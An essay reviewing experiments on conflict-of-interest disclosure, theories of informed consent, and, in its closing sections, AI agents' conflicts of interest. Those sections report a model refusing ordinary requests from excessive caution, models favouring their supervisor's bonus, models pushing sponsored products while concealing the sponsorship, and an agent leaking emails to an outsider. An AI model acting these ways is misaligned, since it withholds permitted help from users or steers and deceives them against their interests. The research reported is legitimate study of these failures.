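People can understand their options and still follow bad advice, as most did in another set of experiments, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013). For the first experiment, the researchers recruited members of the public in Pittsburgh by offering a chance to win prizes. One person, the chooser, picked one of two dice to roll, each with a list of six prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. One list was clearly better, and 98% of people in a trial without advisers preferred it. A stranger acting as adviser recommended one of the dice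 and watched the chooser decide. Conflicted advisers won a roll of their own only if the chooser took the worse die.

When the adviser did not disclose his conflict of interest, 42% of choosers took the worse die. When he disclosed it, 76% did, even though choosers could see the full list of prizes. Those who received bad advice with a disclosure trusted it less than those who received it without one, but they also reported more discomfort at the thought of turning the adviser down. In a second experiment, with bigger prizes and mostly student participants, the share taking the worse die rose from 30% without disclosure to 75% with it.

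Sah and colleagues compare the disclosure to a beggar's request. The adviser intends, or should intend, to warn the client that he gains if she takes his advice, but she hears that he would like her to take it and feels mean if she refuses.

If disclosure pressures people to follow an adviser's recommendation, the pressure should depend on who discloses the conflict and whether the adviser knows about the disclosure. In a third experiment, 75% of choosers took the worse die after the adviser himself disclosed the conflict, compared with 53% after they read about it in a private note from the experimenters. A fourth experiment separated the source of the disclosure from the adviser's knowledge of it. The share who took the worse die was 77% when the adviser disclosed the conflict, 60% when the experimenters disclosed it with his knowledge, and 43% when they disclosed it without his knowledge.

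The fifth experiment tested whether privacy and a chance to reconsider would help. Some choosers decided in front of their adviser, as before, and could change their minds after he left. With disclosure, 71% at first took the worse die, but only 41% stuck with it. Others decided in private from the start, and 42% of them took the worse die after a disclosure, compared with 12% when the conflict was hidden. Privacy and a cooling-off period therefore helped a great deal, but people still chose worse with disclosure than without it.

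Some of these people may simply have been kind. In the second experiment, the six prizes on the better die were worth about $30 more in total, so taking the worse die cost a chooser about $5 on average but won the adviser a roll worth more than that. A generous person might gladly make that trade with a stranger. Sah and her colleagues reply that choosers who received a disclosure in the first experiment were less pleased with their choice, and that many changed their minds once the adviser had gone. This is good evidence that much of the generosity was reluctant, though probably not all of it. The same favour would make less sense for Ana, since fund B costs her about $500 more in the first year and gives her adviser only $400.

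The same experiments produced some evidence of moral licensing. Advisers who had persuaded a chooser to take the worse die could then privately choose either die for themselves. In the first experiment, only 33% of those who had hidden their conflict took the better die, perhaps because taking the die they had recommended helped them believe in their own advice. Of those who had disclosed the conflict, 62% took the better die. The second experiment showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which was not statistically significant.

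A client may also worry about insulting her adviser. If she rejects his recommendation just after he discloses his commission, she seems to be accusing him of putting the commission first. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *Insinuation Anxiety* that this worry arises whether the disclosure is required by law or voluntary, and whether the conflict is large or small. It lessens when someone else makes the disclosure. The worry could be stronger for a client like Ana, who has to face her adviser again, than for strangers who will never meet again.

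Courts and legislators watch for fiduciaries who obtain consent by deceit or pressure. An adviser who accurately explains his commission in person has done nothing improper, but politeness may influence his client's answer without either of them realising it. The legal rules that give a client time to decide may help more than intended. A client who has time to seek independent legal advice before doing business with her own lawyer can decide without him in the room, even if she never consults another lawyer.

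Methods for improving comprehension need care for the same reason. Doctors sometimes use teach-back, in which they ask patients to explain a treatment in their own words. Ana's adviser could ask her to explain the fees and quickly find out whether she had understood them. But this would prolong a conversation in which she finds it hard to say no, so it would be better if someone else asked the questions.

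Disclosure can also make an adviser more persuasive by making him seem more expert. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain note that a patient who hears that a drug company pays her doctor may conclude that he is an expert on its drugs. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers thought bloggers who disclosed a conflict had more expertise, and were more persuaded by them. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about the disclosure. Disclosure raised trust here, whereas in the dice experiments people complied even though their trust fell. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, treats both as unintended consequences of the same policy. A regulator who found that clients trusted their advisers more after a disclosure could easily mistake that for success.

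### When advisers can refuse the conflict

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known general case against disclosure rules in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that such rules expect too much, because they work only if lawmakers pick the right information, firms present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it well. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein cite that paper for the point that consumers often do not know how to respond to a disclosed conflict. But Sah and Loewenstein's own experiments suggest that disclosure can sometimes help clients who make no use of it.

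They first repeated the earlier result with a different task. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew that 409 were filled in. The people they advised saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate the number filled in the whole grid, earning $5 if they came within ten of it. Advisers earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Across 97 pairs, disclosure again made both the advice and the estimates less accurate. The average advice was 29 dots too high when the conflict stayed hidden and 92 too high when the adviser had to disclose it. The average estimate was 14 dots too high without disclosure and 100 too high with it.

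In the next experiment, advisers could choose between $5 for an accurate estimate, which removed the conflict, and $10 for an estimate at least 100 dots too high. 63% chose the conflict when nobody would find out, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose their choice. Disclosure also helped the people they advised, 35% of whom gave an accurate estimate with it, compared with 14% without it. Most of the advisers who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons.

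A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could decide whether to disclose. The results were:

| | No disclosure | Compulsory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Accurate estimates by the people they advised | 30% | 51% | 52% |

Every adviser in the voluntary group who refused the conflict chose to say so. Surprisingly, 11 of the 20 who accepted it also disclosed it. Advisees in this group learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, which made silence look suspicious. Real clients may not notice an adviser's silence. Sah and Loewenstein point out that films that studios release without showing them to critics earn more than films with bad reviews, apparently because some filmgoers do not ask why there are no reviews.

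Disclosure helped mainly by changing what advisers did. In the third experiment, 14 advisers accepted the conflict even though they had to disclose it. The people they advised gave estimates 93 dots too high on average, compared with 89 when advisers accepted the conflict without disclosure. This evidence is thin, because the group was small and because the equivalent people in the second experiment earned more with disclosure. Still, a client would be unwise to count on disclosure to protect her once her adviser has decided to keep the conflict.

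Ana's adviser could refuse payments from funds, so these results are more relevant to her than those of the coin-jar experiment, where advisers could not avoid their conflict. But the advisers in the laboratory gave up only a few dollars. If his clients hold $30 million in fund B at 0.40% a year, Ana's adviser would give up $120,000 a year and have to start charging fees. He is likely to do that only if he expects clients to care about the conflict. Employees of a firm that has built its whole business on commissions may be more like the coin-jar advisers, because they cannot refuse the conflict without leaving.

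Some evidence from outside the laboratory is encouraging. Washington, D.C., required pharmaceutical companies to disclose their spending on marketing prescription drugs, including gifts to doctors, and this spending tended to fall between 2007 and 2010. Sah and Loewenstein note that they cannot tell whether the doctors or the companies were responsible. The fall could also have had other causes.

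### From the laboratory to a real adviser

Real advisers have reputations, and some can lose their licences. Sah and colleagues cite two experimental studies of such pressures. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure could reduce bias when advisers faced sanctions for biased advice. Koch and Schmidt (2010) found that disclosure could reduce bias when reputation mattered and the same two people dealt with each other repeatedly.

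The house-price study also kept the same pairs together, and disclosure still made the advice worse, though four rounds may have been too few for a reputation to form. The estimators learned the true price of some houses, so they could find out if an adviser had misled them. Ana never sees what she would have earned in fund A, so her adviser could keep an excellent reputation with her for 20 years while costing her $23,700. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect. They warn that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition would help Ana only if she could tell which adviser was serving her better.

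Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of the experiments favourable to disclosure are unrealistic. In their view, disclosure works best in the laboratory when it makes clear that the adviser is deliberately lying, because people can then disregard the advice. But a real adviser usually believes what he says, and much of it is probably right, so a client who ignored all of it would lose the benefit of having an adviser.

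The unfavourable experiments are unrealistic too. Many participants were students. The advisers knew they were giving bad advice for money, usually to strangers, and none had professional training or had promised to be loyal. Choosers lost only a few dollars by politely following bad advice, and people might be much less obliging with their retirement savings. Sah and her colleagues found no sign of this when they roughly doubled the stakes, but even then the top prize was a $50 voucher. They also point out that real advisers often have much more to gain, and so more reason to press their clients. The experiments are convincing evidence that disclosure can backfire, and of how it does, but they cannot show how often this happens in an adviser's office.

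The coin-jar, mortgage and dice experiments also leave out how disclosure changes the client's legal position, since nobody in them could recover a loss afterwards. If Ana signs after a proper disclosure, she gives up her claim to the commission, even if the disclosure did nothing to improve her decision. On the other hand, the threat of such a claim may make a real adviser more careful than a student advising in the coin-jar experiment. *Insinuation Anxiety* mentions that disclosure also lets others oversee advisers, another benefit these experiments did not measure. A regulator who reads 500 disclosures from the same firm may notice that it recommends fund B to everyone, which no single client could see.

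## Can consent be valid without understanding?

When Ana signs a form that lets her adviser keep fund B's commission, her signature can have three effects. It can screen out bad proposals, if she would have refused a worse one. It can exercise her authority over her own money. And it can shift a loss to her, because she can no longer claim the commission, or the cost of the switch, from her adviser. If she does not understand the form, her signature does not screen out bad proposals, but it may still exercise her authority, and a court can still leave her with the loss.

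Most of the philosophical debate concerns patients and volunteers in medical research, who often understand very little. *Informed Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) cites a survey of Americans taking part in cancer trials, in which 29% wrongly believed that the trial treatment had already been proved the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) describes a dilemma. If patients must understand what doctors tell them, malpractice is widespread. But if no practical reform would make them understand, requiring them to understand would stop valuable treatment and research.

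### Approval as a filter

Suppose a client receives 100 proposals from conflicted advisers, and 20 of them would harm her. Her approval is evidence that a proposal is harmless only to the extent that she can tell the harmful ones from the rest.

| Client | Harmless proposals she approves | Harmful proposals she approves | Harmful share of her approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can usually tell them apart | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5.3% |
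| Cannot tell them apart | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 20% |
| Finds harmful ones more appealing because of their framing | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 20.9% |

If a client can tell harmful proposals from harmless ones, the chance that a proposal she approves is harmful falls from 20% to about 5%. If she cannot tell them apart, the chance is still 20%, so her signature is no evidence of quality. If the framing misleads her, the chance rises slightly above 20%. This last effect was much stronger in the dice experiments, where disclosure made people far more likely to take the worse die.

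A client who cannot tell harmful proposals from harmless ones would not get better at screening them by refusing more often. If she approved only half of all proposals, she would accept 10 harmful ones instead of 18, but she would also turn down 32 harmless ones that she would otherwise have accepted. A fifth of the proposals she approved would still be harmful.

Advisers may also make a larger share of harmful proposals once they notice that she approves almost anything. If 40 of the 100 proposals were harmful, harmful proposals would make up 13% of the discerning client's approvals and 40% of the other client's.

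A client who cannot tell harmful proposals from harmless ones may still be better off approving them all. Suppose her adviser makes 72 harmless proposals, which gain her $100 each, and 18 harmful ones, which cost her $300 each. If she approves them all, she comes out $1,800 ahead. If each harmful proposal costs her $500 instead, she ends up $1,800 behind and would do better to refuse everything. To know which situation she is in, she needs a rough idea of how often her adviser makes harmful proposals and how bad they are, and she can hardly have that without knowing how loyal he is.

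A client's consent can screen out bad proposals even if the client doesn't understand them, but then someone else must understand them. If Ana shows every proposal to a sister who works in finance and follows her sister's advice, she may reject most of the bad ones without understanding any of them.

### Authorising something and following the rules

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, argue that "informed consent" has two meanings. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally authorises a doctor to do something, with substantial understanding and without others substantially controlling her decision. Authorising is more than going along with something. A child who submits to a head teacher's punishment has not authorised it, and many patients submit to their doctors in much the same way. Ana might do so too if her adviser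 handed her a form and showed her where to sign.

In the second meaning, which Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent, a person consents if the process satisfies the applicable rules. Consent can meet either definition without meeting the other. In their example, a 19-year-old thinks carefully and decides to give a kidney to her badly injured twin, in a state where the age of consent for surgery is 21. She has authorised the operation, but her consent is not legally effective. They also cite a North Carolina statute that made a signed form valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not.

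Section 8.06 of the Restatement of Agency mostly concerns effective consent, since its conditions are largely about what the agent does. Faden and Beauchamp do not object to such rules in principle, because institutions can check a doctor's behaviour more easily than a patient's thoughts. But they think the rules should be judged by the standard of autonomous authorisation. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more real authorisations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer signatures from people who did not really authorise anything. They also allow for cost and practicality, but put the burden of proof on whoever defends rules that depart from the standard.

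This test differs from the filtering calculation. Faden and Beauchamp would count it as a mistake for the rules to accept Ana's signature if she did not understand the commission, even if fund B turned out well for her, but not if she understood it perfectly and made a bad bargain.

*Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* challenges the idea that the law can have its own separate kind of consent. Critics have called informed consent a legal fiction, meaning that courts treat people as having made an autonomous decision whether or not they did. The idea of a separate legal consent answers these critics by denying that such consent is meant to reflect an autonomous decision. But courts sometimes talk as if legal consent does reflect one. In Hurstanger, the judges presumed that the borrowers had understood what they signed, which would have been unnecessary if the law required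 only the correct procedure.

Faden and Beauchamp confined their analysis to medicine and research, and noted that in fields such as contracts and leases people usually speak of "express written consent" instead. Their account of authorisation fits Ana well enough, but "substantial understanding" does not specify how much she must understand. She may know that she is letting her adviser take a commission but have no idea what it will cost her.

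### How little could be enough?

In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill (2003) suggests a less demanding purpose for consent, which is to assure people that nobody has deceived or coerced them. She points out that agreeing to something does not mean agreeing to everything that follows from it. Ana may agree to "put my savings in fund B" without agreeing to "make me $23,700 poorer", even though the first will probably lead to the second. No form could list every consequence of a decision, so consent can never be completely specific.

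Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, therefore treat consent as a waiver. Ana normally has a right to an adviser who takes nothing from the funds he recommends, and by consenting she gives up that right for a particular purpose. Whether the waiver works depends on honest and intelligible communication between Ana and her adviser, not on whether she received or absorbed all the information. *Advance research directives* describes this approach as uncoupling the validity of consent from how much the patient understands. It also notes that once a patient has agreed to a procedure, nobody else has a duty, or a right, to stop the doctor on her behalf. Similarly, a relative who saw Ana's adviser taking the commission would have had grounds to object before she consented, but not afterwards.

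It is hard to decide when communication has succeeded. An adviser can speak honestly and clearly by most people's standards and still leave a client baffled. If that counts as success, the client's consent is valid even though she understood almost nothing. If it does not, valid consent still requires some comprehension, and we must still decide how much.

Millum and Bromwich give the most precise answer, using the example of a researcher testing a drug that has several risks. In the first case, she knows only about risks A and B. She tells a volunteer about both and adds that there may be others nobody knows about. In the second case, she also knows about risk C but tells him the same thing. Both times he understands everything she says and agrees to take the drug. His consent seems valid in the first case but invalid in the second. Since his understanding is the same in both, the difference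 must come from the researcher, who controlled his decision in the second case by hiding risk C.

Millum and Bromwich conclude that disclosure and understanding have separate purposes. Disclosure prevents the researcher from controlling the volunteer's decision by withholding information, so she must reveal whatever she knows, has reason to think relevant to the decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear. She must also explain it in a way he can be expected to follow. Explaining the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish is as bad as hiding them, and scientific jargon may be no better. Research has shown which explanations people tend to misunderstand, and Millum and Bromwich think that researchers who keep using them when better ones are available may invalidate the consent they obtain. The same criticism applies to an adviser who keeps writing "0.60%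 a year" without an example after watching dozens of clients misjudge what it will cost them.

To consent, a volunteer needs to understand only three things: that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. If a doctor asks to take a patient's blood and he says yes because he thinks she asked about the traffic, he has not agreed to the blood test. But a patient who understands the request can agree to the test without knowing its risks, just as someone can lend a friend a car without asking where she is going.

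A defender of the stricter view might reply that nobody could have told the first volunteer about risk C, so his case does not show that people may ignore the risks they are told about. Millum and Bromwich answer that if consent required understanding because understanding lets people protect themselves, the first volunteer's consent should also be invalid, since he is as exposed to risk C as the second.

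Their account still requires Ana to understand her adviser's conflict of interest. Millum and Bromwich hold that a person must grasp exactly how her consent changes what the other party may do. In one of their examples, a researcher discloses her conflicts of interest, but nothing in their account requires the volunteer to understand them, because he is consenting to an injection or an operation. Ana is consenting to the conflict itself, so she must understand that her adviser will be free to recommend a fund that pays him, and to keep the money. She does not have to know that this will probably cost her $23,700. If she thinks she is only confirming which fund he has chosen, her consent is invalid even on this minimal test.

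Agency law is stricter than Millum and Bromwich about facts the fiduciary does not know. In their view, a researcher who negligently fails to learn about a risk breaches her professional duty to keep up with her field, but the volunteer's consent is still valid. Under section 8.06, an agent must disclose facts that he should know, so Ana's adviser could not rely on her consent if he had never bothered to find out about fund A.

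Millum and Bromwich also accept that valid consent is not always enough. They describe Billy, who has epilepsy and is about to join an early trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window, skims the form and asks nothing. He may know enough to give valid consent to the operation, but enrolling him would still seem wrong. They explain this by a second, weaker duty to help people decide well, which becomes more demanding as the stakes rise. On this view, an adviser handling all of Ana's savings should check that she understands the cost, even if her consent would be valid without that understanding.

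This account of authority is convincing. People are entitled to do unwise things with their own money, and Ana would have little control over hers if she had to pass a finance exam first. But it leaves the filtering to the adviser, who has a duty to do it but whose interests conflict with hers.

### Who should bear the loss?

The law could provide that whoever signs must pay, so Ana's consent could shift a loss to her even if she understood none of what she signed. Such a rule might not be fair.

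One argument that consent can be valid without understanding is that an adviser needs to know whether he can rely on his client's agreement. Millum and Bromwich think that a doctor may do nothing wrong by drawing blood from a patient who agreed through a misunderstanding, provided the doctor had no reason to suspect it. In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Miller and Wertheimer reject autonomous authorisation as the test of valid consent in clinical research and ask instead whether the transaction was fair to both sides. An adviser who explained everything clearly and heard a confident yes has a similar case for relying on it.

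Faden and Beauchamp also argue that someone who authorises an act takes on some responsibility for its consequences, provided she understands that she is doing so and the other person acts responsibly and without negligence. Ana could meet the condition about understanding with very little financial knowledge. She would have to realise that if the commission turned out to cost her money, she could not ask for the money back. A client who thought she was only signing for receipt of a document would not have accepted any responsibility.

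Ana's consent also affects her adviser's incentives. In the first year, fund B costs her about $500 more than fund A and pays him $400. If he had to compensate her for the loss, he would end up about $100 worse off and would have no reason to recommend fund B. If her signature leaves the loss with her, he gains $400, although the two of them together are about $100 poorer, leaving aside the value of his advice. A client who understood the arrangement could refuse it or bargain for something better. When Ana signs away her claim without understanding the arrangement, neither the threat of a claim nor her own judgment restrains her adviser.

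### Frankel's conditions

In *Fiduciary Duties as Default Rules*, the legal scholar Tamar Frankel (1995) accepts that clients can waive most fiduciary duties, but only through a procedure that they cannot waive. Under this procedure, the fiduciary must first tell the client clearly that, on this matter, she can no longer rely on him and must look after herself. He must then give her the information she needs to decide independently, especially anything he learned through working for her. She must also be capable of bargaining with him independently.

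The consent procedure is meant to move the fiduciary and the client from a relationship of trust to an ordinary negotiation, in which each looks after their own interests. Frankel writes that the whole relationship must end while they bargain, whereas DeMott writes that an agent is still a fiduciary while asking for consent. Despite this apparent disagreement, both require the fiduciary to tell the client what he knows. Frankel also requires him to warn her to stop relying on him.

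Frankel's reasons for having fiduciary duties make her last condition very hard for someone like Ana to meet. Clients need these duties, she argues, because they cannot easily acquire or understand the expert's skills, and checking his work would cost them more than it was worth. A notice telling Ana to look after herself does not give her those skills. If she cannot judge the expert's recommendations, she will not be able to bargain over his commission either. Taken strictly, the condition would prevent many ordinary clients from waiving a conflict they did not understand, unless they had help. Frankel also thinks that some duties should not be waivable at all, for instance where the quality of the consent is doubtful, or where society needs to preserve institutions that depend on trust.

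In medical research, patients can receive a notice without understanding it. *The fiduciary obligation of the physician-researcher in phase IV trials* argues that an informed consent form follows Frankel's procedure, because it warns patients that the research will compromise some of their doctor's usual obligations to them. But 64% of the cancer patients in the survey that Millum and Bromwich cite did not recognise that joining a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. Many of them probably assumed that their doctors had chosen what was best for them.

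In *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993), Easterbrook and Fischel argue that fiduciary duties are ordinary contract terms, which judges supply because the parties would find it too expensive to write them out. Judges should therefore choose the terms the parties would have agreed on if information were plentiful and bargaining cost nothing. They say stricter rules would not enrich clients, because agents would charge more or leave the business. This is a fair concern for a saver with $5,000, who could lose access to advice.

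Their argument is weaker when the client does not understand the contract. They hold that an actual agreement always prevails over the one that judges would have supplied. If unconflicted advice would cost Ana less than about $9,100, a well-informed Ana would probably refuse to let her adviser take fund B's commission. But Ana has signed, so on their view she is bound by the term anyway.

### "I trust you to decide"

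People often consent to let someone they trust decide for them, instead of approving a particular plan. When researchers asked Americans what informed consent meant, one of the most common answers was letting the doctor do whatever he thought necessary or best. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can autonomously authorise her doctor to make every decision about her treatment. *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (O'Neill, 2002) argues that autonomy and trust, on some conceptions of each, can support one another. Ana relies on this kind of consent whenever her adviser buys something for her without asking, and most clients would find it exhausting to approve every purchase.

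Deferring to the adviser works badly when the question is whether to let him act under a conflict of interest. He has to ask the client because the commission might distort his judgment. If she replies, "I trust you to decide," she leaves the question to that same judgment. Her reply is sensible only if the commission does not sway him, which is what she was supposed to consider. The reasoning is circular, and a disloyal adviser would get the same answer as a loyal one. She is then like the client who approves 90% of everything. Her reply would also fail Frankel's test, because it shows that she still relies on him.

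Trust in an adviser's loyalty is not circular if it rests on evidence that does not depend on his word. Ana might have learned from a former colleague that he once turned down a large commission because the product was bad for his clients. His professional qualifications would not help, because they are evidence of skill rather than loyalty. Bok (2014) argues in *Trust but verify* that patients have good reason to be sceptical when doctors ask for their consent, and that treating trust in caretakers and medical institutions as necessary invites abuse.

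Ana could also tell her adviser, "I know the money may influence you, and I'm willing to take that chance." This is not circular, because she does not assume that he is loyal. Her consent does not screen out bad arrangements, but it is a real exercise of her authority and makes the best case for leaving her with the loss. She still needs some idea of how much she could lose. If she thinks she might lose a few hundred dollars and her adviser knows that the likely loss is $23,700, he should correct her before he accepts her consent.

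## Can today's AI agents disclose their conflicts, and do users notice?

Suppose Ana leaves her adviser and installs an app that invests for her. She types "Put my $100,000 somewhere sensible for 20 years", and an AI agent compares funds, chooses one and places the order. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks for a user with limited supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, which is software that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write more. The agent can also use tools such as a web browser or a brokerage account. If fund B pays for the business the agent sends it, Ana has much the same problem as before, but it is less clear who has to tell her about the payment and whether she would notice its influence if nobody did.

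### Who owes the duty?

Software cannot be Ana's fiduciary because it has no legal personality. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that an AI agent cannot make agreements, own property or lose a licence. A developer can program it to behave dutifully, but this creates no legal duty, and a lawsuit cannot deter a program with no money or reputation to lose.

Scholars therefore look to the provider, the company that develops or deploys the agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a literary agency called LitAI, which uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. LitAI would be the author's agent in law. The software could not even be a subagent, someone an agent appoints to help, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal. LitAI would have to take full responsibility for whatever the software did. Other products create no agency relationship with the user. A traveller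 who books a cheap flight through an airline's own AI agent is the airline's customer, much as Mr Johnson was the car dealer's.

One company may have trained the language model in Ana's app, another may run it on its computers, and a third may have written the app. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that this arrangement does not fit agency law, which assumes one principal and one agent. Ana has no contract with most of these companies and cannot see or change their instructions. But human agents also work in firms and use subcontractors, and Ana chose one company to invest her money, so it seems natural to treat that company as her agent. The harder problem is that the company may know little about the model it has bought.

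Instructions from the AI company and the app developer usually outrank the user's. Developers give a language model standing instructions in a "system prompt", a text sent along with each user's messages that the user normally does not see. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, cite OpenAI's published rules of February 2025, under which its models should obey the platform first, then the developer, then the user. If the developer's system prompt favours fund B and Ana asks for the cheapest fund, she may not get it.

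A human agent need only obey lawful instructions, so an AI agent that refused to launder Ana's money would not be disloyal to her. The law therefore does not demand the complete loyalty that Cheong and colleagues warn could be dangerous, where an agent ignores its provider's safety rules and might help a criminal. Unlike those safety rules, a secret preference for fund B protects only the companies that profit from it.

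Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted fiduciary duties. The terms instead contained warnings about professional advice, disclaimers and limits on liability. OpenAI's agreement with business customers expressly states that neither side is the other's agent. This is not decisive if the relationship is an agency in substance. But under the approach in Hopcraft, a court would ask whether the provider had undertaken to be loyal, and these terms make it harder to argue that it had.

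Some software companies do accept such duties. Greenwood notes that firms selling to lawyers often agree to act as the law firm's confidential agent, because the lawyers might otherwise lose the legal privilege protecting their clients' information. Providers can evidently accept limited duties when their customers insist on them. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that consumers should have similar protection. He accepts that conversational AI owes its users no fiduciary duty today, but thinks the companies that design and deploy it should meet a fiduciary standard.

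### Commercial interests and accidental ones

The most familiar conflict comes from the provider's business interests. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and pays the higher price because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets what he asked for and may never learn that he could have saved $25. A human agent who did this would breach his duty of loyalty. Providers might also favour their own products, or sell advertisers a place in the agent's answers.

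An AI system can also acquire tendencies in training that conflict with the user's interests. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that pays more for a record player because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits values the system learned in training. The developer meant to teach it some such values, but other tendencies may be accidental. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time, although no brand had paid for the preference. A rating less than 0.1 stars higher was enough for a competitor to overcome this preference, and so was authoritative-sounding marketing copy, even if the clinical evidence it cited was invented.

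So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, looked for something closer to divided loyalty than a preference for famous face creams, which is more like a habit than a goal. They asked eight models to advise a fictional company on spending decisions, such as whether to continue a $75,000 research programme. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million, and cutting the programme would raise that income immediately but reduce future revenue. They told every model to be objective and to consider long-term value. They varied whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and whether the company was on course to miss the bonus target or just clear it.

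When the company was about to miss the target, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget on average. The extra cut was 4.3% for models reporting to the auditor and 3.5% for those reporting to the board. These extra cuts disappeared when the spending had no effect on operating income. In a follow-up, models responded more strongly when the bonus would go to their own supervisor than to another executive.

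Nobody had told the models to look after the chief executive, so this may be a conflict that no one chose. However, the gap between the chief executive's models and the auditor's was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The gap between the chief executive's models and the other two groups combined was significant. Three of the eight models showed no significant tendency to favour their boss. Because So and Imas picked the models after pilot tests, the models do not represent AI systems in general.

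Outsiders can also turn an agent against its user. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that handed over 124 emails containing sensitive personal information because someone other than its owner claimed the request was urgent. This is a security failure rather than a conflict of interest, but the user may find the result equally disloyal.

A provider knows about its commissions and could describe them to Ana in a sentence or two, but it can disclose an accidental tendency only after discovering it, which requires tests like these. Under section 8.06, a provider that never tested for such tendencies might be in the same position as an adviser who never bothered to find out about fund A.

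### Do agents disclose their conflicts?

Greenwood's evaluation comes closest to testing an AI agent against the duties of a human one. He wrote a contract setting out duties of loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, put its terms in the system prompt of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and gave the model 47 tasks. He used simple rules to check specific duties, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase, and then used another language model to judge whether each response as a whole was what a good fiduciary would have done.

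In the April 2026 run, the model passed 33 of the 40 consumer tasks and all seven business tasks. The consumer failures all came from excessive caution. When a user asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, the model replied that it could only make purchases from approved sellers. It refused to recommend a restaurant for the same reason. Declining ordinary requests like these makes a fiduciary much less useful, but it is a different fault from disloyalty.

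The results provide much less evidence about conflicts of interest, because the relevant rule applied to only three of the 47 tasks. The model passed all three, but an agent that mishandled one in three conflicts would still do so about 30% of the time. In one of these tasks, a user wanted the best 65-inch television for under $1,500, and the model was supposed to disclose any links to sellers. It suggested three televisions without clearly disclosing anything. It still passed the conflict check because no payment seemed to have influenced the recommendation, and the judging model gave it a weak pass overall.

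Another task shows how easily a test can score a model as loyal when it has disclosed nothing. The user asked which project management tool to sign up for, and the right response was to disclose a referral deal, such as a 5% commission, and recommend a tool on its merits. The model declined to help with a subscription and did not mention a deal. In an earlier run, the checking software had detected no payment and recorded a pass. Greenwood has since changed the software to mark such cases as not applicable.

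Greenwood's test also made disclosure more likely, because the system prompt spelled out the model's duties, which the consumer terms he surveyed do not promise. The test used a small model from 2024 and judged what it wrote, not how it handled anyone's money. Greenwood does not claim to have tested whether a model stays loyal through a long conversation, or whether its training might override the contract.

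Other researchers have instructed models to be disloyal. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how 23 language models handled conflicts between users and advertisers. In one test, the system prompt gently encouraged the model to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the leading models recommended it. According to Cheong and colleagues, most models also concealed the sponsorship, usually by omitting information or framing it selectively rather than by lying.

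*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the evaluation on ten freely available models and two older OpenAI models. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. The OpenAI models also promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. But when the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options, the share of sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the ten models and to zero for the OpenAI models.

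This is an impressive result for a request of about 30 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. If Ana asked for such a table, she would probably see that fund A charges 0.10% and fund B 0.60%. She might then avoid fund B without learning that it pays the app's provider. That would fit the earlier evidence that people use information about costs better than information about commissions. But she would have to think of asking. Mr Johnson did not know there was a commission to ask about, and a user who trusts her agent has little reason to request a table before she accepts its advice. A provider might also instruct its agent to discourage such comparisons.

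These experiments show how models behave under a particular kind of instruction, but they don't measure how often real providers give it. Providers do have a motive to give it. In 2024, *Ads that Talk Back* described chatbots as a tempting but risky place for personalised advertising. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that by 2026 large companies were experimenting with sponsored content in AI services.

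### Do users notice the steering?

Salvi and colleagues tested whether people could tell when a chatbot was selling to them. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A computer had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time.

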